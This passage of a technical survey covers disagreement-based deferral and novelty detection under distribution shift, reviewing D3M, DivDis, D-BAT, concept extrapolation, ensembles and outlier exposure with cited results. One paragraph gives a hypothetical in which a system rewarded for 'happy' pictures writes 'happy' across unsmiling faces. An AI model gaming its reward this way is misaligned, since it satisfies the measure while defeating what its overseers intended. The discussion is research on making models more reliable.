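Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised D3M that searches every hypothesis with a low error rate on familiar data. They consider problems with two labels, and assume that the correct rule is among these hypotheses and doesn't change after deployment. Their reasoning applies the unanimity argument to error rates. If the model makes more errors on the new inputs, the correct rule disagrees with it more often than before, so at least one accurate hypothesis does. If no accurate hypothesis disagrees with the model more often, then the shift hasn't raised its error rate.

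The reverse doesn't follow, since hypotheses can disagree more while the model stays correct. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which increased disagreement would prove harm, but no real shift can meet it. The increase must be at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error rate on familiar data. But the increase is a change in the probability of one event, that the two hypotheses disagree, so it can't exceed the total variation distance, which is at most $\kappa$.

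The guarantee of few false alarms therefore covers only shifts that don't increase disagreement among accurate hypotheses. If the hypotheses included "familiar", the odd rule that treats new backgrounds differently, using the tank classifier in the desert could set off a false alarm even when the model labelled every tank correctly.

The idealised method can also miss harm, because it compares the largest disagreement on new inputs with the largest on familiar ones, and these may come from different hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis disagrees with the model on 10% of familiar inputs and 5% of new ones, while the correct rule disagrees on 5% of familiar inputs and 8% of new ones. The model's error rate has risen from 5% to 8%, but the largest disagreement has fallen from 10% to 8%. More data wouldn't help, but a more accurate model would, because two hypotheses that each make few errors on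 familiar inputs can't disagree about many of them.

Low disagreement may also mean that the search for disagreement failed. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula Detectron uses to train its rivals can miss the greatest possible disagreement, even when training successfully optimizes that formula. In a related task, estimating how badly a model might do on new data, the paper's corrected formula found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases tested.

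D3M and Detectron's alarm both test batches rather than single inputs, so a batch of 200 could contain one dangerous input without triggering an alarm. When D3M raises an alarm, someone still has to decide which inputs to refuse.

### The iteration argument

A more abstract objection is that it may be impossible for any general method to extend safely to new cases. It comes from work on automated ontology identification, which tries to find the part of a trained model's computation that corresponds to a human concept, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. People label only the easy cases, which they can judge with certainty.

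Suppose a method never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always correctly answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set it started with. The designer can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. The process can stop only when no cases are left, so a few easy labels would be enough to build a perfect oracle.

Proponents of the argument doubt that this is possible, because extending a concept to strange cases can depend on what people value. If an operation turned a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, the dog's organs would work, but it would starve because it couldn't digest ordinary food. A diamond mirrored the same way would be as good as the original. Labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond.

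Even if the requirements hold, the argument has a gap, because adding a case in every round doesn't guarantee that the process reaches every case. For example, if the easy cases are the numbers from 0 to 1, and successive rounds extend them to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, the process never reaches 2.

The argument also depends on every round being perfectly safe. If each round has an independent 0.1% chance of adding a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label after 1,000 rounds is about 63%. So the argument doesn't rule out a method that is usually right a short distance beyond its data.

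Ambiguity-based deferral avoids the paradox because labeling one case doesn't always settle another. Suppose the tank learner labels every desert picture on which "type" and "brightness" agree, then adds those pictures to its training data. Both hypotheses already give those labels, so neither is ruled out, and the version space and disagreement region stay the same. The learner stops after one round and can resolve more cases only with an outside label, such as a person's answer about an American tank in sunshine.

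The argument allows designers to train a new predictive model in each round, perhaps with different sensors. That could help, but new sensor readings add information, so the oracle would no longer come from the original labels alone.

The conclusion that no method can meet both requirements in general still holds, but for a simpler reason. If two hypotheses fit all the available information and disagree about every remaining case, any further answer is a guess. A deferring system can answer cases beyond its labeled examples only because the designer has already excluded some hypotheses. If none of the remaining hypotheses about a dog's health includes digestion, they will all agree that the mirror-image dog is healthy.

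### The error rate that would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be the error rate on inputs that are both novel and agreed upon:

$$\Pr[h(x) \ne y \mid x \text{ is novel and } x \notin \mathrm{DIS}(V)].$$

Researchers could score deployment inputs separately for novelty and disagreement, then get correct labels for two groups of inputs on which the hypotheses agree, one novel and one familiar. If the error rates were similar, refusing the novel inputs would have little benefit. A much higher error rate on the novel inputs would mean that the hypotheses make the same mistakes there. If the hypotheses made no errors on about 300 labelled novel inputs, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, but only for the kind of novelty sampled.

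Detectron's experiments come close to testing this case. As its designers added rival classifiers, accuracy rose on the CIFAR-10.1 pictures on which all the classifiers still agreed. But those pictures look much like the training set, so the result provides little evidence about inputs that are far from it.

Studies of language models have measured how often unanimous answers are wrong, but not how unfamiliar the questions were. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three standard tests, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, an expert-level test, they agreed on 29% of the questions and were wrong on 79% of those. These questions were harder, but may not have been less familiar. Eight answers are also not a full version space, so the results count more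 against trusting a small panel than against the unanimity argument itself.

Agreement does carry some information. When 34 models answered 169 radiology questions in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), correct majorities tended to be larger than incorrect ones. The difficulty is that models make the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a formula for how often $M$ models all choose the same wrong answer:

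$$\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^M]\, s^M.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, and $s$ is the chance that a model picks the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. Suppose five models are each 95% accurate on nine questions out of ten and 10% accurate on the tenth, with $s = 0.9$. They are unanimously wrong on about 3.5% of questions. If each model had the same average accuracy, 86.5%, on every question, they would be unanimously wrong on about 0.003%.

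Using better models may not remove this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Using models from different companies doesn't remove it either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 difficult science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

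Another way to test a unanimous answer is to present evidence against it. *Unanimously Wrong* also reports that when models were given retrieved evidence against their shared answer, they abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones, so roughly three-quarters or more of the shared mistakes remained.

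## Ordinary-looking inputs on which hypotheses disagree

Hypotheses can also disagree about inputs that look familiar. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It may then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Their X-rays look ordinary, since the training images include many collapsed lungs and many chests without a drain, but a rule based on the lung and a rule based on the drain would classify them differently.

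In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model needs the wrong rule to get the best score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, and that judgment may use information that isn't in the picture. The most accurate models then all rely on the ink and all fail without it, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. In an underspecified problem, the correct rule scores as well as some wrong ones, so chance details of training can determine which rule the model learns.

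One of their examples is a standard model of epidemics. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose cases are growing at a rate of 0.2 per day. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ fit this rate. With the first pair, the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 5%.

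D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models were about equally accurate for British people, but their accuracy varied widely for people the study classed as non-British. The models' ranks in the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135).

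### Why distance barely registers the difference

A distance over many features gives the deciding feature little influence. The American tank in sunshine passed the novelty check because its single mismatch was small compared with the ordinary variation in background. If images have $n$ random yes-or-no background features, the distance between two images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, while a mismatch in tank type adds only 1. The standard deviation is about 5 for 98 background features and 50 for 10,000, so describing the background in more detail makes the mismatch harder to detect.

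In a mathematical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of simple neural networks that differed only in their random weights and had the same error on the training distribution. They moved every test input by the same small amount, in a direction chosen to harm one network. That network's error roughly tripled, while the other's barely changed. A novelty score computed from the inputs alone would be the same for both networks, so it couldn't show which one was failing. Comparing their predictions would at least show that they had diverged.

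### Training models to disagree

An ordinary ensemble may not contain the rival rule. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits, so several networks trained separately on the tank pictures might all learn brightness. They would then all give the same wrong answer about the American tank in sunshine.

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis to search for rivals deliberately. Their illustration is a set of pictures with cows on grass and camels on sand. DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly, but the heads must also give different answers on unlabelled pictures from the place where people will use the system. One head may then learn to recognise the animal while another learns the background. The training objective to minimise is

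$$\sum_i E_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i B_i.$$

Here $E_i$ penalises head $i$ for errors on the labelled data. $I_{ij}$ is the mutual information between the answers of heads $i$ and $j$ on the unlabelled data. It measures how much one answer reveals about the other. The penalty $B_i$ keeps head $i$ from giving nearly every unlabelled input the same label. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these terms.

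Mutual information works better here than a count of differing answers. A head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer disagrees with it everywhere, yet uses the same feature. If both labels are equally common, the mutual information between the two heads is 1 bit, the same as between a head and its exact copy. If all four combinations of tank type and brightness are equally common, the mutual information between "type" and "brightness" is zero.

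After training, DivDis obtains labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head. A system built for deferral could instead keep all the heads and refuse any input on which they differ.

The main test used photographs of water birds and land birds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture that showed a water bird on land or a land bird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. DivDis, with two heads and 16 labels for choosing between them, was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background. An ordinary two-model ensemble was 34.8% accurate, and using labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%, so the labels were of little use unless training had produced a suitable model to choose.

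*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains models one after another. The second model must fit the labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, the colour and shape of handwritten digits both predicted the label in the training data, but only shape predicted it in the test data. Test accuracy rose from 12.3% with ordinary training to 90.2% with D-BAT.

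Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails if telling labelled data from unlabelled data is easier than learning a second useful feature. The second model can then copy the first on familiar inputs and give the opposite answer on all others, so their disagreement would show only that an input was unfamiliar. Training could therefore produce, by accident, the construction that turned any novelty rule into a disagreement rule.

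### How dependable is the search?

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* and found that both depend heavily on the unlabelled data. D-BAT works best when the misleading feature gives the wrong answer on every unlabelled input, and DivDis works best when it does so on half of them. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points under other conditions. Neither method can separate the two features if they are still correlated in the unlabelled data.

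Performance also depended on the network, falling by up to 20 points when the second-best combination of architecture and earlier training replaced the best. Raising the number of hypotheses from two to five did not meaningfully improve performance.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that a diverse set of hypotheses needn't contain a good one. Suppose two unlabelled pictures both show Soviet tanks. One hypothesis labels them Soviet and American, another labels them American and Soviet, and a third labels both American. Any two of these hypotheses agree on at most one picture, but none labels both correctly.

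This is a serious problem for a system that must choose a hypothesis, but less so for one that defers. The three hypotheses disagree about both pictures, so a deferring system would refuse both. For each wrong answer, deferral needs only one surviving hypothesis that contradicts it, even if that hypothesis is wrong about everything else. But the search must still find that hypothesis. Marchant and colleagues proved that Detectron's training formula can miss the greatest possible disagreement, and they note that D-BAT's formula has no guarantee against this either.

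More recent work applies the idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies according to what people prefer. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, attach 100 heads to such a model and use a few labelled comparisons from a new user to decide how much each head should count. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ errors on these comparisons, its weight is

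$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

A head with no errors therefore gets about 20 times the weight of a head with three. The method, called HyRe, improved accuracy by 20% across 32 sets of preferences with up to five labels. The gain was much smaller on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The smaller of two models rose from 88.4% to 88.5% after five labels for each kind of task, and to 89.7% after ten.

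HyRe adds fixed random networks to its heads to keep them different but doesn't train them to disagree, and nothing guarantees that they will stay different. On four datasets with other kinds of shift, including satellite and wildlife photographs, reweighting the heads did no better than weighting them equally. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the behaviour those tasks required. Disagreement about preferences may also have no single correct resolution, much as an ordinary photograph can have several valid labels.

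### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, applies a similar idea to goals. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, starts with the old definition of death as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition once worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always occurred together. Armstrong and his co-authors call the breakdown of such a correlation "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

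In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". If a system is rewarded for "happy" pictures and learns to edit the text, it could write "happy" across an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants the system to detect that the text and expression no longer match, and to propose several possibilities for what the reward was meant to track.

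*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a video game. The player is rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore fitted the training rewards equally well. The researchers then placed the coin at random. Their system examined 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards and produced two candidate goals matching these two rules. It could then ask a person to choose between two pictures, one for each goal, or pursue the average of both goals.

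| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained player | 59.13% |
| Player pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| Player whose goal a person chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a person clearly helped, although the player still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Unlike the standard player, it also trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, so the extra practice may explain some of the gain. Aligned AI keeps the algorithm private, so others can't easily check the result.

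A system can pursue both goals instead of deferring, but only if one course of action satisfies both. This works for a player who can collect the coin and then go right, but not for a classifier, which can't label a tank both American and Soviet.

### Disagreement caused by unreliable labels

Incorrect labels also create rival hypotheses, because different guesses about which labels are wrong lead to different rules. In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) use these rival hypotheses to decide when a model should abstain. They estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, then flip labels at random with those probabilities to produce plausible versions of the correct data. They discard versions with an unusually high or low share of flips, train a model on each of the others, and measure the share of these models that disagree with the original one.

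They tested the method on 992 laboratory experiments that looked for enhancers, segments of DNA that regulate genes. Each experiment had 13 recorded features, such as the gene's location and the type of cell. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, predicted which held-out experiments would succeed. The hit rate is the share of the experiments carried out that succeed. When the system abstained on 20% of cases, choosing those cases by disagreement gave a hit rate 10.7% higher than choosing them by low confidence.

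The held-out experiments came from the same collection as the training data, so the gain didn't depend on a shift to unfamiliar inputs. But Nagaraj and colleagues didn't compare disagreement with a novelty score, and the result comes from one small data set. The method also assumes that the designer knows how often labels are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues used each experiment's p-value as its chance of a false positive, which is only a rough substitute for the error rate.

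A second test used intensive-care records in which the researchers had deliberately corrupted 20% of the positive labels. Using a related measure to choose which 40% of patients to abstain on reduced errors by 6.6% compared with using confidence. But that measure also used the test patients' noisy labels, information that the confidence score did not use.

### Would a better novelty score catch these inputs?

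A defender of novelty-based abstention can reply that the score should measure combinations of features. This works in the tank example. The 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and for nearly all of them, each of the four possible combinations of values appears about 250 times in the training images. The exception is tank type and brightness, for which only two combinations appear. A system that refused any image with an unseen pair of values would therefore refuse the American tank in sunshine, without needing labels or any knowledge of the two rival rules.

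But the toy example makes this easy by listing "type" and "brightness" as features. A camera supplies pixels, and a trained network may not keep type and brightness separate. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if a network has discarded a feature in favour of a simpler one, later steps can't recover it. If the network kept only brightness, American and Soviet tanks in the same sunshine would have identical features, and no distance or combination computed from those features could tell them apart.

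Checking larger combinations soon causes too many refusals. There are about 1.2 billion groups of six among the 100 features, and each group can take 64 combinations of values. With 1,000 training images, a typical combination is missing by chance only about once in 7 million cases. Even so, an ordinary new image would contain about 170 combinations that the system had never seen, so a rule that refused any of them would refuse practically everything. (Some dangerous inputs, such as thousands of near-copies of one mistake, look normal one by one however the score combines their features.)

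Many broken correlations are also harmless. In AXRP, Armstrong describes pictures of two handwritten zeros or two handwritten ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of smaller features, such as the upper-left curve of a zero, also predict the label. Armstrong proposes checking which features appear separately in unlabelled data. A zero above a one would suggest treating the two digits as separate features, while pictures that combined the left half of one digit with the right half of the other would suggest a different division.

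A designer could reduce needless refusals by checking only features that predict the label. In the tank example, the system would then refuse an image only if its type pointed to one label and its brightness to the other. This is the same as the disagreement rule, since each predictive feature is a hypothesis. A program could find these features without the designer knowing them in advance, but it would need labelled images and a description of them that includes the right features.

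More data of the same kind may not help a learner tell which feature to trust. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers learners with data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If the misleading feature doesn't vary distinguishably between environments, the reliable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. Data from a few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

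## Kinds of thing never seen in training

A learner that defers when its hypotheses disagree can catch a mistake only if some hypothesis gives a different label. This helps little with a class never seen in training, because the learner has no correct label for it. Suppose a classifier can answer only "cat" or "dog" and someone shows it an airplane. Every hypothesis is wrong, as with the sunlit tractor, so realizability fails. The learner defers if the hypotheses happen to disagree, but if they all answer "dog", it gives that answer just as it would for a real dog.

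Nothing in training makes the hypotheses disagree about kinds of thing that were absent from the training data. A hypothesis only has to separate cats from dogs, and one that does so by nose length will label anything with a long nose a dog. Li and colleagues, in their critique of out-of-distribution detection, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled the dogs trucks, with nearly the same confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

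Large networks have the same problem. Li and colleagues took 14 ImageNet classifiers and set each cut-off so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed. Using the usual confidence scores, the classifiers then accepted, on average, over 60% of pictures from three outside collections. One of these, ImageNet-OOD, contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, still accepted 45% to 56% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, depending on the score. A stricter cut-off would reject more of them, but also many ordinary pictures that show several objects, because the models give those low confidence scores too.

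Li and colleagues report a similar failure for text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in an outside collection. This is weaker evidence, because accepting those pairs may have been right. They come from image captions, but they have the same three possible labels as the training pairs.

### More data, less disagreement

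More training data can make deferral worse at catching airplanes. Suppose each hypothesis labels an animal a dog if its nose length, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds some cut-off, and a cat otherwise. The range of cut-offs that fit the data shrinks as random labelled examples accumulate. Suppose airplane noses fall at random on the same scale. After 9 labelled animals, the hypotheses that still fit disagree about at most one airplane in five, on average. After 999, they disagree about at most one in 500. The learner now labels almost every airplane a cat or a dog instead of deferring, although it has learned nothing about airplanes.

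The same shrinking is what makes deferral practical for cats and dogs, since a learner that never narrowed its hypotheses would never stop asking.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and modeled the plausible last-layer weights with a bell curve. As they added training data, the curve narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did about as well as an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights. With unlimited data, the curve would shrink to a point and disagreement would be zero everywhere, so a test based on disagreement would treat every input as familiar, even kinds of thing never seen in training.

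However, the experiment varied only the last layer. Separately trained networks can also learn different features, so their disagreement may not vanish in the same way.

Larger models can also reduce disagreement. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 networks trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured how much the groups disagreed about photographs of house numbers. Larger groups disagreed less because their averages approach the same prediction, and they slowly got worse at detecting that the photographs were unfamiliar.

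But less disagreement doesn't always mean worse detection. When Kirsch widened simple networks trained on handwritten digits, they became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, even though they disagreed less about them. Disagreement also fell on the digits, so the clothing still stood out. A detector that compares scores can still work in this case, but a learner that defers only when its hypotheses give different labels will answer once they all give the same one.

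### Novelty scores can miss the same inputs

Checking whether an input is unlike the training data can miss unseen classes. Most novelty scores for neural networks use features that the classifier learned, and training doesn't select for features that distinguish classes missing from the training data.

Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it correctly classified 95% of new pictures from these classes. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, meaning it ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random picture from the known classes only 53.7% of the time. Refusing unfamiliar inputs and deferring when hypotheses disagree both fail here, since the dog looks like a familiar cat by either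 test.

Even when the features contain the difference, a distance over all of them can hide it, as the background did in the tank example. Li and colleagues looked for the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from each outside collection. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife, so a designer would need pictures of the unseen classes to know which directions to use.

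They estimated the best that any feature-based score could do by training a linear classifier on features from both the known and the unknown pictures. Even with this unfair advantage and features from the largest model, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, though a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better. Adding a confidence score to Mahalanobis distance helped some models detect textures but didn't clearly help with the other two collections. The confidence score can't help where known and unknown pictures have the same features, because the network computes it from those features.

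Pretraining on more kinds of thing generally helps, because the network learns more features. But some of the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so the test classes weren't really new to those models.

A designer could avoid the classifier's features altogether by modelling the density of the training pictures. Li and colleagues object that density answers a different question. Whether an input probably came from elsewhere depends on the ratio

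$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{elsewhere})}{p(x)},$$

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers treats those farthest from 0 as the most suspicious, which gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, treats the largest numbers as the most suspicious and reaches 0.921, the best possible.

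The example shows that a better density model can be a worse detector, but a designer who doesn't know where the unfamiliar inputs will come from is safer with the accurate model. If the unfamiliar numbers were centred on −2 instead, the perfect model would still score 0.855 and the wrong one would drop to 0.079.

Accurate models of pictures can still fail badly at detecting unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested an image generator trained on ImageNet, scoring each picture's novelty by how well the generator could remove noise from it. This method detected wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed on textures, which the generator could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

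### What ensembles detect in practice

Experiments show that ensembles often help detect classes never seen in training, which suggests that such classes do give hypotheses some reason to disagree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks on handwritten digits, each from different random starting weights, and averaged their probabilities. When they tested the networks on letters, adding more networks made the averaged prediction much less certain, while predictions for digits stayed confident. The networks agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Uncertainty rose similarly when networks trained on house numbers received pictures of objects, and when networks trained only on dogs received pictures of other things.

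The networks disagreed about letters, without being trained to, because training on digits left their behaviour on other shapes partly to chance. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement involves no comparison with the training inputs, so only experiments can show whether it detects unfamiliar ones.

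Ensembles also have an advantage over the strict deferral rule, because they give probabilities as well as labels. Suppose one network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99. Both choose the same label, so a learner that looks only at labels would answer, and a measure based only on the top label would be zero. But the mutual information, which measures how far the probabilities differ, is about 0.21 bits. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared several such measures and found that mutual information was the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

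However, mutual information did poorly in a larger test. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives each score's AUROC.

| Score | Average of nine collections | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
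| Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Average of the five energy scores | 0.902 | 0.924 |

The ensemble was useful, but disagreement alone did worse than a single network's entropy. As with the fair coin, the networks' predictions can all be uncertain without disagreeing. If all five networks assign equal probability to each of the 200 classes for an image, their mutual information is zero. Many unfamiliar images were closer to this case than to one in which the networks assigned high probability to different labels.

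The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Researchers picked its unfamiliar images because a network was confident about them. Disagreement therefore seems most useful where confidence fails, but confidence was already fairly informative in most of these tests. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensembles help mainly because each network misses different unfamiliar images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors.

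Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, directly compared ensembles with feature density, the novelty score that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. The "credal wrapper" in the table keeps a set of possible probabilities instead of a single average. "Similar" classes are harder to tell from the known ones than "distant" classes are.

| Detector (AUROC) | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, distant | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, distant |
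|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Feature density | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and feature density performed about equally well. On ImageNet, the ensemble improved detection of distant classes but barely helped with similar ones, and feature density was much worse than a single network on the similar ones. One would expect this if similar classes share most of the features the classifier uses. However, feature density is only one novelty score, and others may do better.

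### Hospital records and mixed ensembles

Disagreement also did well on hospital data. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, trained a model to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, then tested whether it could recognise newborns as a new group. They drew 512 samples from the model's distribution over its weights. Disagreement among the samples, measured by mutual information, had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.688 for confidence. An ensemble of separately trained networks reached 0.752.

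Their own score did slightly better, at 0.815. For each class $k$, it divides the variance of the sampled probabilities by their average $\mu_k$, then adds up the results:

$$\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}.$$

A difference between 1% and 3% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one between 50% and 52%, which makes disagreement about an unlikely class easier to see.

Newborns still either survive or die, so they aren't strictly an unseen class. The second test is a closer match, because it gave Japanese characters to models trained to classify clothing. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.724 on that test, compared with 0.665 for confidence. Toure and Stephens warn that neither result shows that such scores are reliable detectors in general, and they didn't compare the scores with a measure of distance from the training data.

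Ensembles can also fail because their members are too similar. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks for graph-shaped data made very similar predictions, even on data that differed from their training data, where their errors grew. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studied networks that outline objects in images, ensembles kept more of their disagreement than other methods and detected unfamiliar images best.

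One way to get different members is to use different kinds of model. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) combines an ordinary classifier with two classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The first of these compares a picture with the names of the known classes, and the second is a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the combination had an AUROC of 0.822 on similar unseen classes, while the three classifiers scored between 0.751 and 0.777 separately. On wildlife, the combination scored 0.930 and the separate classifiers scored between 0.871 and 0.891.

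The mixture isn't always the best choice. On unseen kinds of texture, it scored 0.777, while the simple classifier on CLIP's features scored 0.807 alone. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ordinary classifiers with different designs did about as well, averaging 0.840 to the mixture's 0.841. The mixture's main advantage was that it required training only about 12 million parameters, instead of 124 million for the ensemble. It rates inputs by combining disagreement between its models with uncertainty within each one, so the results don't show how much disagreement contributed.

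### Adding "none of these"

Ensembles add more predictions about which known label fits, but they don't add the correct answer. A more direct solution is to add a third label, "other", to "cat" and "dog". The correct rule can then be among the hypotheses, and deferral works as intended. A rule that labels an airplane "dog" and a rule that labels it "other" may both fit the training data, so the learner defers to a person, who can now answer "other" instead of having to choose between two wrong labels.

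The designer still has to decide where the rules may use the new label. If they may use it anywhere outside the training set, the learner will defer on every new cat. If they may use it only far from the known cats and dogs, deferral again amounts to refusing unfamiliar inputs. Examples of "other" can narrow the choice, but only if they resemble the inputs the system will receive later.

Li and colleagues tested this with a network that learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but couldn't reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues therefore recommend an "other" class only where designers can collect representative examples. They doubt this is possible for self-driving cars, which keep encountering different kinds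 of unexpected situations.

Words can supply some of the missing answers without any pictures. A method called NegLabel gives CLIP a list of words unlike the names of the known classes, and treats a picture as unfamiliar if it matches those words too well. Adding words helps only if the model can tell which answer fits the picture. In tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, NegLabel raised the AUROC for similar unseen classes on ImageNet from 0.689 to 0.732, but lowered it from 0.618 to 0.550 on unseen kinds of texture and from 0.719 to 0.659 on unseen kinds of satellite image.

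Outlier exposure also uses examples of unfamiliar things, but doesn't add a label. Developers train the classifier to answer correctly on familiar pictures and to spread its probability evenly over the known labels on a collection of outliers. The objective to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $u$ gives every known label the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the outliers. This builds a novelty check into the confidence score. It wouldn't help a system that looks only for disagreement, because networks that have all learned to be evenly split give the same prediction.

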